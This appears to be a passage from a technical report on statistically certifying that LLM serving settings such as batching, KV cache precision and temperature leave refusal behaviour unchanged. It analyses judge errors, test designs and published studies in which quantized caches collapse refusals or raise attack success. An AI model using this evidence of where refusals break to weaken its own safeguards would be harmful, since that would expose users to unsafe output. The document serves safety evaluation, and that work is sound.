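Kadadekar's May 2026 paper applies the paired method to batching, which would not change a model's outputs if arithmetic were exact. It combines four experiments, all at temperature zero. The first compared batches of up to 32 requests with single requests in three models of one to three billion parameters. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, while labels for capability questions, such as multiple-choice science, changed in 0.14%. Taken at face value, these rates mean that batching changes safety labels about 3.6 times as often as capability labels.

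Rescoring weakened this reading. *Technical Report 138 v2* reports that the refusal detector recognized "can't" with a straight apostrophe but missed it with a curly one. Fixing the bug removed five false changes, all from a single prompt, and reduced the total from 49 to 44. Of those 44, 26 were towards unsafe (down from 31) and 18 towards safe, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.29$). The report's breakdown by task implies that only 12 of the 44 concerned refusal. The other 32 were on tests of truthfulness and social bias, which the study also counted as safety.

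The later manual review accepted 17 of 63 apparent flips, which lowered Kadadekar's estimate for safety to about 0.16%. That is close to the 0.14% for capability, which is easier to score because the software only has to read the letter of an answer. In the second experiment, which covered 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The first result therefore appears to come mostly from scoring errors and the choice of models.

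Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more safety flips (a correlation of 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, since a consistent scorer changes its label only when the text changes. The result still suggests comparing texts as an easy first check, because this doesn't require scoring them for safety.

To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had previously flipped, this time on an H100 GPU. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 flipped again, but none did with batch-invariant kernels, which also left all the text unchanged. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused those 22 flips. The experiment does not show how common such flips are, because he selected cases that had flipped before.

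In the remaining experiment, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and tested whether the content of other users' requests matters. He found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 points or more, so it could have missed a rise as large as his usual three-point margin. He also confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which would dilute any effect.

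In this experiment, 28 of the 31 flips went towards unsafe. If the flips were independent, chance would almost never produce such a split. But Kadadekar pooled them from three batch conditions, which probably reused the same prompts, so one unstable prompt may account for several flips. This imbalance is a reason to run a larger test. With only 31 flips in a study of 14,250 records, any effect on the average is likely to be small.

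### Errors by the judge

All these counts depend on the judge. Researchers often check a judge by comparing its labels with another's, using Cohen's kappa to allow for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept its own label proportions. On the four public prompt sets, Kadadekar's two judges, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed on 95.5% of answers. They would have agreed on 73.5% by chance, so kappa was 0.83.

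Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 148*, measured a kappa of only 0.69 for the same two judges on a mixed set that included questions about bias and truthfulness. He attributes the difference to the prompts, because judges can recognize a plain refusal more easily than a biased or untruthful answer. His rule allows a single judge when kappa is at least 0.70 and otherwise requires a majority vote among several. Under that rule, a kappa measured on one set of prompts cannot justify using a single judge on another.

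Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when almost every answer has the same label. On StrongREJECT, the two judges disagreed on about two of 1,877 answers, yet kappa was slightly below zero because the agreement expected by chance was 99.9%. On JailbreakBench, both judges labelled every answer safe, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. Kadadekar's software reported this as a perfect 1.0. In such cases, the raw number of disagreements is more informative.

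Judges may also disagree because they score different things. When Kadadekar added two specialist safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, their kappas with the general judges ranged from −0.13 to −0.26. He attributes this to the classifiers flagging the harmful request even when the model had refused it. He also did not use the classifiers' intended prompt formats, which may have contributed. A certificate about refusal needs a judge that scores the model's response rather than the request.

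Random judging errors create false flips. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, two safe answers receive different labels 3.9% of the time. The false flips occur in both directions and tend to cancel in the average, but at a three-point margin they raise the number of prompts needed for TOST from 190 to at least 370. *The Instability of Safety* measured this noise using prompts whose five answers at temperature zero were identical. Its judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for one Qwen model and on 1 of 643 for the Llama model. An issuer can prevent false flips between identical answers by scoring each distinct text once and copying the label.

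Judge errors can also hide a real change. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The measured difference in the unsafe rate is then $0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$ times the true difference. A real rise of 3.5 points would appear as 2.7 and, with enough prompts, could pass a test with a three-point margin. This shrinkage makes a false alarm less likely in a test for a difference, but in an equivalence test it makes a setting with too large a rise more likely to pass. The issuer can compensate by tightening the margin to $3 \times 0.78 = 2.3$ points if human labels give a reliable estimate of the judge's error rates.

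That correction works only if the judge makes the same errors at both settings. It fails if a setting changes the style of the answers in a way that affects the judge, as the curly apostrophe did. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes in style can substantially affect how well common safety judges perform. Human reviewers should therefore check answers from both settings, again without knowing which is which.

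Reviewers should also read pairs that the judge did not mark as flips. Reviewing only the apparent flips, as in the batching study, can remove false ones but cannot find any the judge missed, so Kadadekar's 0.16% may be too low. Finding missed flips takes a large sample. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen unflipped pairs and finds no missed flips, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed flips is still about 1% by the rule of three, roughly six times Kadadekar's estimate.

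## Testing whether settings interact

To test for interactions, an issuer has to choose which combinations of settings to run. Statisticians call each combination a cell. Chimeraforge's 72 cells, for example, come from cache precision (16-bit or 8-bit), batch size (1, 8 or 32), prefix caching (off or on), speculative decoding (off or on) and temperature (0, 0.7 or 1.0). To test whether any other setting alters the effect of cache precision, it helps to group the cells into 36 contexts. Each context is one choice of the other four settings and contains two cells, one for each cache precision.

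If proofs of exactness have already reduced the 72 cells to six, the issuer can test them all. Choosing which cells to test becomes a problem when the server runs ordinary kernels and any of the five settings might change an answer.

### Four designs

A full factorial tests all 72 cells, which include a matched pair in each of the 36 contexts. It measures the cache's effect in every context, so the issuer doesn't have to assume anything about interactions. Chimeraforge rejected this design as wasteful, arguing that most of the interior combinations are uninformative and that a full crossing would break the matched pairs. But a full crossing keeps every pair, and nobody can know that the interior is uninformative before testing it.

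Testing combinations of settings is sometimes practical. Chimeraforge generated 14,400 answers from three small models in just under seven hours on a laptop GPU. At that speed, running 3,400 prompts in each of 72 cells would take about five days for one small model. For a 70-billion-parameter model on several GPUs, the same test could require too much compute.

Chimeraforge instead used the star, which starts from a central context (batch size 1, both features off, temperature 0) and changes one setting at a time. This adds six contexts, for 14 cells in all. The other four settings have 37 possible pairs of levels, such as batch size 8 with prefix caching on, and the star includes 24 of them. It omits the 13 pairs in which both settings differ from the center, including batch size 32 with temperature 0.7, so the star does not test the planned deployment.

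A fractional factorial tests a chosen fraction of the cells and changes several settings at once. Its weakness is aliasing, which means that two different effects produce the same pattern of results. Suppose an issuer considers only cache, batch size and temperature, at two levels each, and runs four of the eight cells:

| Cache | Batch size | Temperature | Unsafe rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 1 | 0.7 | 1% |
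| 16-bit | 32 | 0 | 1% |
| 8-bit | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 8-bit | 32 | 0.7 | 9% |

These four cells can't show whether the cache affects the rate. The average is four points higher with the 8-bit cache (5%) than with the 16-bit cache (1%), but the results would be the same if the cache had no effect and the rate were 9% whenever a batch size of 32 was combined with a temperature of 0.7. Running more prompts in these cells would not help, because distinguishing the two explanations requires combinations of settings that were not tested.

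A larger fraction can limit aliasing to effects that are less likely to matter. With two levels per setting, the four settings other than cache form 16 contexts. The issuer can code each of these settings' levels as −1 and +1, keep the eight contexts in which the four codes multiply to +1, and run both caches in each. In these 16 cells, the interaction between cache and temperature is aliased only with the four-way interaction among cache, batch size, prefix caching and speculative decoding. Aliasing is more serious for three-way interactions. For example, the issuer cannot separate the interaction among cache, batch size and temperature from the one among cache, prefix caching and speculative decoding.

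Every estimate from this fraction is also an average over the other settings. If the 8-bit cache adds eight points only when batch size is 32 and temperature is 0.7, the estimated interaction between cache and temperature is four points. Averaging improves precision, so if flips are independent, the fraction needs only about a quarter as many prompts per cell as the star. But the fraction leaves out batch size 8 and temperature 1.0. Estimating the effect of each setting and every pairwise interaction with all the original levels would take at least 27 cells.

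Drug regulators accept a similar reduction in testing, called matrixing, when manufacturers test how long medicines keep. The European Medicines Agency's *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002) warns that matrixing may have too little statistical power to detect interactions, which could lead a manufacturer to wrongly pool data from products that behave differently.

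The covering array comes from software testing. In pairwise testing, as Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, define it, every possible pair of parameter values appears in at least one test. Nine contexts are enough for the four settings other than the cache:

| Context | Batch size | Temperature | Prefix caching | Speculative decoding |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | off | off |
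| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | on | on |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | on | off |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | on | on |
| 5 | 8 | 0.7 | off | off |
| 6 | 8 | 1.0 | off | on |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | off | on |
| 8 | 32 | 0.7 | off | off |
| 9 | 32 | 1.0 | on | off |

The list needs at least nine contexts because batch size and temperature alone have nine pairs of levels. Running each context with both caches takes 18 cells and covers all 37 pairs at each precision. Context 1 is the star's center, and context 8 is the planned deployment.

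The array can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. If the cache raised the unsafe rate in context 4, the reason could be the batch size, prefix caching, speculative decoding or some combination of them. The nine contexts provide only nine measured differences, but describing how the cache's effect varies takes 20 numbers, even if the issuer ignores combinations of three or more other settings. One number is for the effect at the center, six are for single changes and 13 are for pairs of changes.

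Software testers can tolerate this because they are looking for failures, and a program that crashes can be debugged afterwards. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40% of the failures in a web server were each triggered by a single value and another 30% by an interaction between two parameters. Nearly 90% involved three parameters or fewer. These figures are encouraging for bugs such as a corrupted cache block, but refusal rates differ from crashes because two effects on a rate can cancel. A context may therefore look normal even though it contains a pair of settings that causes trouble in other contexts.

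| Design | Cells | Answers at 3,400 prompts per cell | What an issuer can learn |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Full factorial | 72 | 245,000 | The cache's effect in every context |
| Star | 14 | 48,000 | Whether any one other setting alters it |
| Two-level fraction | 16 | 54,000 | Average interactions, if the aliased ones are negligible |
| Covering array, both caches | 18 | 61,000 | Whether trouble appears in contexts that include every pair |

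A setting that fails to run can also remove more contexts from a covering array than from a star design. Speculative decoding never started in Chimeraforge's study, and the star design lost only the context meant to test it. The same failure would remove four of the nine contexts in the covering array, and with them four pairings of batch size and temperature that don't involve speculative decoding.

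### Measuring an interaction with matched prompts

To measure the interaction between cache and temperature, the issuer runs each prompt in four cells: both caches at temperature 0 and both at 0.7. Score an unsafe answer as 1 and a safe one as 0. In $Y_{10}$, the first subscript means that the cache has changed to 8-bit and the second that the temperature has not changed. For each prompt, compute

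$$w = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

The average of $w$ over $n$ prompts estimates the interaction, and its spread gives the standard error:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 - n\hat I^2}$$

Suppose a test uses 3,400 prompts. At temperature 0, changing to the 8-bit cache turns 40 safe answers unsafe and 28 unsafe answers safe. At 0.7, it turns 45 unsafe and 23 safe. The net rise in unsafe answers is 12 at temperature 0 and 22 at 0.7, so the interaction is 10/3,400, or 0.29 percentage points. If no prompt flips at both temperatures, the standard error is 0.34 points and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.86. The interval lies within a one-point margin, so the interaction passes.

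The number of prompts follows from the formula for a single comparison, with the two flip rates added together:

$$n = \frac{8.56\,(f_1 + f_2)}{m^2} = \frac{8.56 \times (0.02 + 0.02)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}400$$

This sample size is based on 80% power and assumes that 2% of prompts flip in each comparison, that the two comparisons are independent, and that there is no true interaction. The interaction test needs twice as many prompts as one comparison at the same margin, and each prompt runs in four cells instead of two.

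Independence is a convenient assumption, and the number of prompts actually needed could be lower or higher. If half of the flips occur on the same prompts and in the same direction at both temperatures, they cancel in $w$, and 1,700 prompts are enough. If those prompts flip in opposite directions instead, the issuer needs 5,100. If random sampling raised the flip rate at temperature 0.7 to 6%, the requirement would double to about 6,800, unless the issuer drew several answers to each prompt.

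Existing test sets are small by comparison. The four public sets that Chimeraforge used contain 1,263 prompts in total, and the study took at most 100 from each set per cell. With 100 prompts and 2% flips, the 90% interval for an interaction extends about 3.3 points on each side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a three-point margin even if the estimate were exactly zero.

Testing quickly becomes impractical with smaller margins or higher-order interactions. In the earlier example, several interactions shared a three-point allowance, which left 0.21 points for each. One test at that margin requires roughly 75,000 prompts per cell. Testing a three-way interaction at a one-point margin requires about 6,800 prompts in each of eight cells.

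### Why separate results cannot replace this test

An issuer can skip testing the interaction for contexts where it has shown that the cache's effect is within the margin, but the interaction itself can still exceed the margin. For example, the cache could lower the unsafe rate by 2.9 points at temperature 0 and raise it by 2.9 at temperature 0.7. Both effects are within the three-point margin, but the interaction is 5.8 points. If the issuer used the result at temperature 0 to predict the cache's effect at other temperatures, it could be wrong by nearly twice the margin.

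Comparing significance tests is also an unreliable way to detect an interaction. Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the cache turns 14 answers unsafe and 6 safe at temperature 0, and 16 unsafe and 4 safe at 0.7. The estimated interaction is only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.4, so the data neither establish an interaction nor exclude one larger than a point. Yet McNemar's test gives $p = 0.12$ at temperature 0 and $p = 0.01$ at 0.7, which could be misread as showing that the cache matters only at the higher temperature.

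The issuer therefore needs an interval for $I$ itself that lies entirely inside the margin chosen for interactions. Finding "no significant interaction" is especially weak evidence that the settings don't interact, because a test for an interaction has less power than a test for a single effect with the same prompts.

### Searching for a difference and certifying every cell

If the cache had no effect in any of a study's 72 cells, testing each cell at the 5% level could still give three or four false alarms by chance. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The issuer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

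Holm's correction is the right protection for someone who wants to claim that the cache is harmful in a particular cell, but it doesn't support a claim that all the cells are equivalent. To be significant after the correction, the smallest of 72 p-values must be below 0.0007. In a cell where every flip goes the same way, that takes at least 12 flips, or a change of 12 percentage points if the cell has 100 prompts. Adding cells makes the threshold stricter, so an issuer who treated "nothing significant" as a pass could make passing easier by testing more settings.

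Chimeraforge found no significant cells after Holm's correction and calls that count the most important number for bounding its claim. The count does very little to bound the claim because each cell has so few prompts.

To claim that every cell is equivalent, the issuer can use an intersection-union test, which starts from the assumption that at least one cell is outside the margin. The issuer runs an equivalence test in each cell at the ordinary 5% level and makes the claim only if all of them pass. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because if some cell is outside the margin, all the tests can pass only if that cell's test passes, which has a chance of at most 5%. This holds for any number of cells, even when their results are correlated.

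*Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies the intersection-union method to trials of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with the union-intersection method, in which each test must use an error threshold stricter than 5% to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

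The intersection-union test loses power because a single failure blocks the claim. If no interaction existed and each of the star's six interactions were tested with 80% power, all six would pass only 26% of the time, assuming independent results. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,600 prompts per cell instead of 3,400. In Chimeraforge's study, 60 of 72 equivalence tests passed, which is not enough for a claim about all 72.

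The issuer can't drop the failures and certify the rest with the same 5% error rate, because that rate applies only to a list chosen before the test. Suppose ten settings lie exactly at the margin. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one enters the certificate is about 40%. An issuer who wants to choose the list afterwards can test the shortened list again on new prompts or apply Holm's correction to the p-values from the equivalence tests. Applied to those p-values, the correction does support a claim about the settings that pass.

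### The gap between the highest and lowest estimates

The range, the highest estimate of the cache's effect minus the lowest, can be a misleading summary of an interaction study because it grows with noise. Even if the cache has the same effect in every context, noise makes the estimates differ, and the range is then the gap between the two most extreme errors. Testing more contexts makes extreme errors more likely. For independent, normally distributed estimates with the same mean and standard error, the expected range is 2.7 standard errors for seven contexts and 4.2 for 36.

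With 2% flips and no interaction at all, the expected ranges in percentage points are:

| Contexts tested | 100 prompts per cell | 3,400 prompts per cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 (star) | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 (covering array) | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 36 (full factorial) | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A rule that failed any study whose range exceeded three points would usually fail a star with 100 prompts per cell, even if nothing was wrong. It would also penalize an issuer for testing more contexts.

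Chimeraforge reports an "interaction spread" of 4.42 points and compares it with a three-point margin. The spread is the range across 72 combinations of model, prompt set and context (not the 72 serving combinations). All 23 of the study's flips fall in 12 of these combinations, each with about 90 prompts. If those 12 are independent, noise alone would give an expected range of about five points, so the reported spread is not evidence for or against an interaction.

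The issuer can also use the intersection-union test to bound the true range of the cache's effects across the star's seven contexts. If, for each of the 21 pairs of contexts, the interval for the difference between the cache's effects lies within the margin, the issuer can claim that the true range does too.

### Batch size 16 and other untested levels

None of these designs includes a batch size of 16, though they might test 8 and 32. Inferring the model's behaviour at 16 from those two sizes is called bracketing, and drug regulators have rules for it. The ICH, an international body that harmonizes drug standards, set them out in the guideline Q1D, which the European Medicines Agency adopted in 2002. A manufacturer that sells a medicine in three strengths and three container sizes can test only the highest and lowest strengths in the largest and smallest containers, which is four of the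 nine combinations.

Bracketing assumes that the extremes represent everything between them. Under the guideline, it is inappropriate unless the manufacturer can demonstrate that the chosen sizes are the extremes. If container size and fill both vary, the largest and smallest containers may not be the extremes, because stability can depend on other things, such as the ratio of surface area to volume. If the extremes differ in stability, the manufacturer must treat the products between them as no more stable than the less stable extreme.

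The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* describes a consolidated revision that supersedes Q1D. ICH's draft of that revision keeps these rules and also covers studies that test every combination. A manufacturer who wants one shelf life for all combinations can use the shortest estimate. Pooling the data may justify a longer one, but only if a statistical model that includes interactions shows that the combinations are similar enough.

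Batch size does not meet the standard for bracketing on ordinary kernels. Those kernels may split a sum differently at each batch size, so the rounding errors have no natural order, and the error at 16 need not fall between the errors at 8 and 32. Container size, by contrast, affects a drug through physical quantities that a manufacturer can measure.

Temperature changes the probabilities smoothly, but the worst case can still occur at an intermediate temperature. Suppose the refusal token leads the compliance token by one unit on a borderline prompt, and the 8-bit cache cuts that lead to half a unit. In the two-token model used earlier, the cache doesn't change the probability of compliance at temperature 0, but raises it by 15 percentage points at temperature 0.5 and by 10.9 at temperature 1. An issuer who tested only temperatures 0 and 1 would miss the larger effect between them.

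Listing only the levels tested is safest. If the operator needs batch size 16, adding it to the test is usually easier than proving that 8 and 32 are the extremes. For a server with continuous batching, the issuer could instead certify "up to 32 requests" and test under realistic traffic, recording how often each batch size occurred. That test would support a claim about the same mix of batch sizes, but an operator whose server ran mostly at 16 would need a separate check.

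### From a screen to a certificate

An issuer can combine these methods by using a small share of its prompts to screen many contexts and most of them to test the contexts that the screen flags. The nine-context array is a reasonable screen. With 1,000 prompts in each of its 18 cells, the issuer could flag any context in which the cache appears to change the unsafe rate by more than one point. At a 2% flip rate, this would detect a true two-point change in a given context about 99% of the time. If the cache had no effect, the issuer would still have about a 20% chance of flagging at least one context. Holm's correction would reduce such false alarms, but at this stage missing an interaction is worse than running an unnecessary follow-up test.

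Suppose the screen flags context 8, which has a batch size of 32 and a temperature of 0.7. The issuer then tests every combination of batch sizes 1 and 32 and temperatures 0 and 0.7 with each of the two caches, leaving the other two features off. These eight cells can show whether batch size changes the cache's effect, whether temperature does, or whether only the two together do. With 3,400 prompts in each cell, the pairwise tests reach the one-point margin. A flagged context with more features switched on would need a larger follow-up, because more features could be changing the cache's effect.

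The follow-up needs new prompts because the screen selected context 8 partly for its high estimate. Some of that excess is probably luck, and reusing the same answers would count the luck twice. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, face a similar problem in certifying compressed models for checking clinical information. Their system uses the compressed model when its decision margin is large enough and otherwise passes the decision to the 16-bit original. In one analysis, they set the candidate thresholds and calculated the error bounds from the same data, and they call the results estimates, not a formal certificate. Their formal version uses separate data and corrects for choosing among configurations. At a 5% permitted rate of disagreement, this version raised the estimated deployment cost of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model only from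 25.8% to 26.7% of the original's, but the highest cost among their 11 models rose from 40.2% to 48.4%.

Even if the screen flags nothing, the issuer would still need to run the intersection-union test on fresh prompts to claim that the cache's effect is within one point in all nine contexts. The test would need about 3,000 prompts per cell for an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is zero. Passing in nine contexts would not show that the effect is within one point in the other 27, which are unmeasured and where effects could add up differently. The issuer should either leave those 27 out of the certificate or state the assumption that covers them.

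If the follow-up confirms that the 8-bit cache is harmful above temperature zero, the issuer can remove those combinations from the envelope, which excludes 24 of the 72 cells. Operators could still use the 8-bit cache with greedy decoding, or the 16-bit cache at any temperature, if the evidence covers those settings.

Alternatively, the issuer can split the certificate and give the 8-bit cache its own limit at each temperature. Lazem and Teahan had good reason to split theirs by type of decision. Their pooled certificate permitted 5% disagreement with the original model, but one model disagreed with its original on 17.4% of its decisions to reject a clinical finding. With separate certificates for accepting and rejecting, three of the 11 models had no certifiable rejections and had to pass them all to the original. One of the three disagreed with its original too often, and the other two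 made too few rejections for a reliable bound.

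## Interactions found in published studies

Published studies have found large interactions between serving settings, but most concern accuracy or exact wording, and only a few concern refusal. Some results that sound like interactions are main effects, which are the effects of one setting on its own. In *The Instability of Safety*, for example, the average consistency of a model's answers to a harmful prompt fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. This drop is a main effect of temperature and does not show whether temperature matters more with an 8-bit cache.

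### Weight precision and temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They covered 161 of the 162 configurations in the full factorial design. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 answers, or 2,000 per configuration.

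Precision usually had a small main effect. With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest increase, from 18.5% to 36.0%, was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model. Raising the temperature changed average attack success only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable in vulnerable models.

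Prasad and Pal measured the interaction with a Compound Degradation Index, which appears to be the combined rise in attack success minus the sum of the separate rises. This is the additive interaction needed for a safety limit. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. If so, the worst combination raised attack success by 4.5 percentage points more than the sum of the separate rises, and the best by 19.5 points less.

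Prasad and Pal conclude that quantization and temperature do not systematically compound. This is a fair summary of the general tendency, but it does not mean the two settings act independently. If the interaction is −19.5 points, an issuer who measured the effect of 4-bit weights only at the higher temperature would underestimate their effect at temperature 0 by 19.5 points. An interaction of +4.5 points would also exceed a three-point margin.

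The positive figure may be noise. All the published rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each came from 200 prompts with ten answers per prompt. If 5% of prompts flipped in each comparison, the standard error of one interaction would be about 2.2 points. Nine models, two reduced precisions and five temperatures above zero give about 90 interactions, and the highest of 90 estimates would be around five points by chance. The negative figure is harder to explain as noise unless far more than 5% of prompts flipped.

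Other evidence on 4-bit weights is less reassuring. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and refusal across 51 combinations of model and weight format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusal fell by at least 12 points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, the two 4-bit and 8-bit methods that Prasad and Pal tested.

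The two studies may conflict because they tested different sets of models, and both found that the effect of precision depends on the model. They also measured different outcomes. A model that stops refusing but gives a useless answer fails a refusal test, but its answer may not count as a successful attack. An issuer therefore can't use a finding about attack success to support a certificate about refusal.

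Very low precision can be dangerous when combined with a strong attack. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143* describes a multi-turn attack that succeeded every time against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with roughly 2-bit weights. Demonstrating an interaction would also require the attack's success rate at full precision and the success rate of a plain request at both precisions. All the report's experiments used temperature 0, so they provide no evidence about the effect of temperature.

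### Cache precision and the model

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested how the effect of cache precision varies between models. A certificate covers one fixed set of weights, so the model is not a serving setting. But if the effect of cache precision depends on the model, a certificate for one model cannot be reused for another.

The study covered 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts from five test sets. It left the weights alone and rounded only the keys and values, with greedy decoding. These are some of the refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests:

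| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1.5% |

Lowering cache precision from 16 to 4 bits reduced refusal by 89 points in the small Qwen model and by 0.2 points in Gemma. The interaction between cache precision and model is therefore about 89 points. Even within the Qwen family, the 7-billion-parameter model failed at 4 bits but the 72-billion-parameter model did not.

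The paper's best-known result is that Mistral lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, rose only 3%. The 15.2% is a conditional flip rate, the share of prompts refused with the 16-bit cache that the model answered with the 4-bit cache, so it doesn't count flips in the other direction. The published rates imply that 50 of 328 refusals became compliance and 44 other prompts went from compliance to refusal. The net fall in refusals is six prompts, or 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 1.9-point rise to a 4.2-point fall.

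This result shows that the cache changed the outcome for 94 of 520 prompts, adding 50 failures and removing 44. These changes matter if some of the new failures are more harmful than the ones they replaced, which an average rate would not reveal. The result does not establish that Mistral's average refusal rate changed, or that any change is within three points.

Qwen's loss of refusal is far too large to cancel out, but it may not mean that the model gave attackers useful help. Its perplexity at 4 bits rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it could barely predict ordinary text. It also refused 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.8%, while apparently complying with 90% of harmful AdvBench ones. A model in that state probably produces a lot of incoherent text. Human reviewers told to count gibberish as refusal still confirmed the high flip rate on a sample, which is hard to reconcile with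 the perplexity.

The 8-bit results are more relevant to ordinary deployments. Across all 11 models, refusal rates changed by at most 0.6 points on AdvBench and by less than two points on HarmBench. Mistral had the largest change, on HarmBench, where seven prompts flipped to compliance and one flipped to refusal. The 90% interval for that fall is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the result narrowly fails a three-point equivalence test.

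These 8-bit caches used evenly spaced integer levels, whereas an FP8 cache rounds differently. The same researchers ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM with real FP8 caches on 100 AdvBench prompts. Refusal fell from 99% to 93% with E4M3 and to 69% with the less precise E5M2. The conditional flip rate for E5M2 was 30.3% (30 of 99; 95% interval 22% to 40%). This was a small test of one model, but it shows that "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a certificate.

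### A diagnostic for damaged refusals

The paper also offers a test, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), for choosing how to repair a model that refuses less reliably when its cache is compressed. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up a key or value. A simple quantizer uses one step size for every channel in a layer, so a few channels with very large values make the steps coarse for all of them.

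For example, 3 bits divide a range into seven steps. If all channels share a step size and the largest runs from 0 to 70, each step is 10 units wide, and every value in a channel that runs from 0 to 4 rounds to zero. If the small channel carries information the model needs to refuse requests, that information is lost. Giving the channel its own step size of about 0.57 would preserve most of it.

PCR measures how much separate step sizes help:

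$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate step sizes}}{\text{flip rate with one shared step size}}$$

The operator first quantizes one layer at a time to find the layer that causes the most flips. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, quantizing the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals. The operator then compares shared and separate step sizes at that layer. For Qwen, separate step sizes prevented just over half of the flips (PCR = 54.5%).

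A high PCR suggests that large values elsewhere are causing the loss of information needed for refusal, and that finer step sizes will fix most of the damage. A low PCR suggests that this information is in the large-valued channels themselves, so the operator should keep the critical layer in 16 bits. The operator also counts how many layers cause flips on their own, because repairing one layer is not enough when the damage is spread across many.

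The repairs worked well in some models. Keeping Qwen's first two layers in 16 bits cut its conditional flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. In Mistral, using a separate step size for each group of 64 channels cut the rate from 15.2% to 7.3%.

The paper describes PCR as a 20-prompt diagnostic, but the search for the critical layer needs at least 50, and two models produced no flips on the first 20. The claim that PCR predicted the right repair for every model is also overstated. In one 3-bit test on a smaller prompt set, the recommended grouping did not help Mistral and increased Llama's flips by 46%.

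PCR can help an operator seeking a certificate choose a cache format worth testing. It does not estimate how often the repaired model refuses, so the operator still has to compare the repaired setting with the reference.

### Cache precision with other settings

The appendices to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* contain some of the few refusal tests that vary cache precision together with another setting. The researchers repeated the AdvBench test at a temperature of 0.6 on four models, using three random seeds. Three models had 4-bit caches, and Gemma had a 2-bit cache.

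With sampling, conditional flip rates stayed within one point of their greedy values in Mistral, Qwen and Llama, and fell by 4.7 points in Gemma. This is fairly good evidence that sampling does not greatly worsen damage already visible at temperature 0. It is weaker evidence about damage that appears only when the model samples, because the test did not include an 8-bit cache. The conditional flip rate also excludes prompts on which the model moves towards refusal, so the net interaction could be large even if the rate changes little.

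To test the effect of context length, the researchers placed between 512 and 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before 100 harmful prompts and used a 4-bit cache. Qwen lost 91% to 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral lost 1.5% to 13.8%, with no steady trend. Each Mistral figure is based on only about 63 refusals, so the test could have missed an interaction of several percentage points.

The test of speculative decoding is harder to interpret. With a 4-bit cache, the large model refused none of the requests, and the draft model's acceptance rate showed no obvious sign of the change. But even with a 16-bit cache, the model refused only 12 of 19 direct harmful requests, compared with 18 of 19 in the main experiment. With greedy decoding and an exact acceptance rule, speculative decoding should reproduce the large model's own answers, so something else must have differed, perhaps the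 acceptance rule or the prompt format. The experiment therefore cannot isolate an interaction between speculative decoding and the cache.

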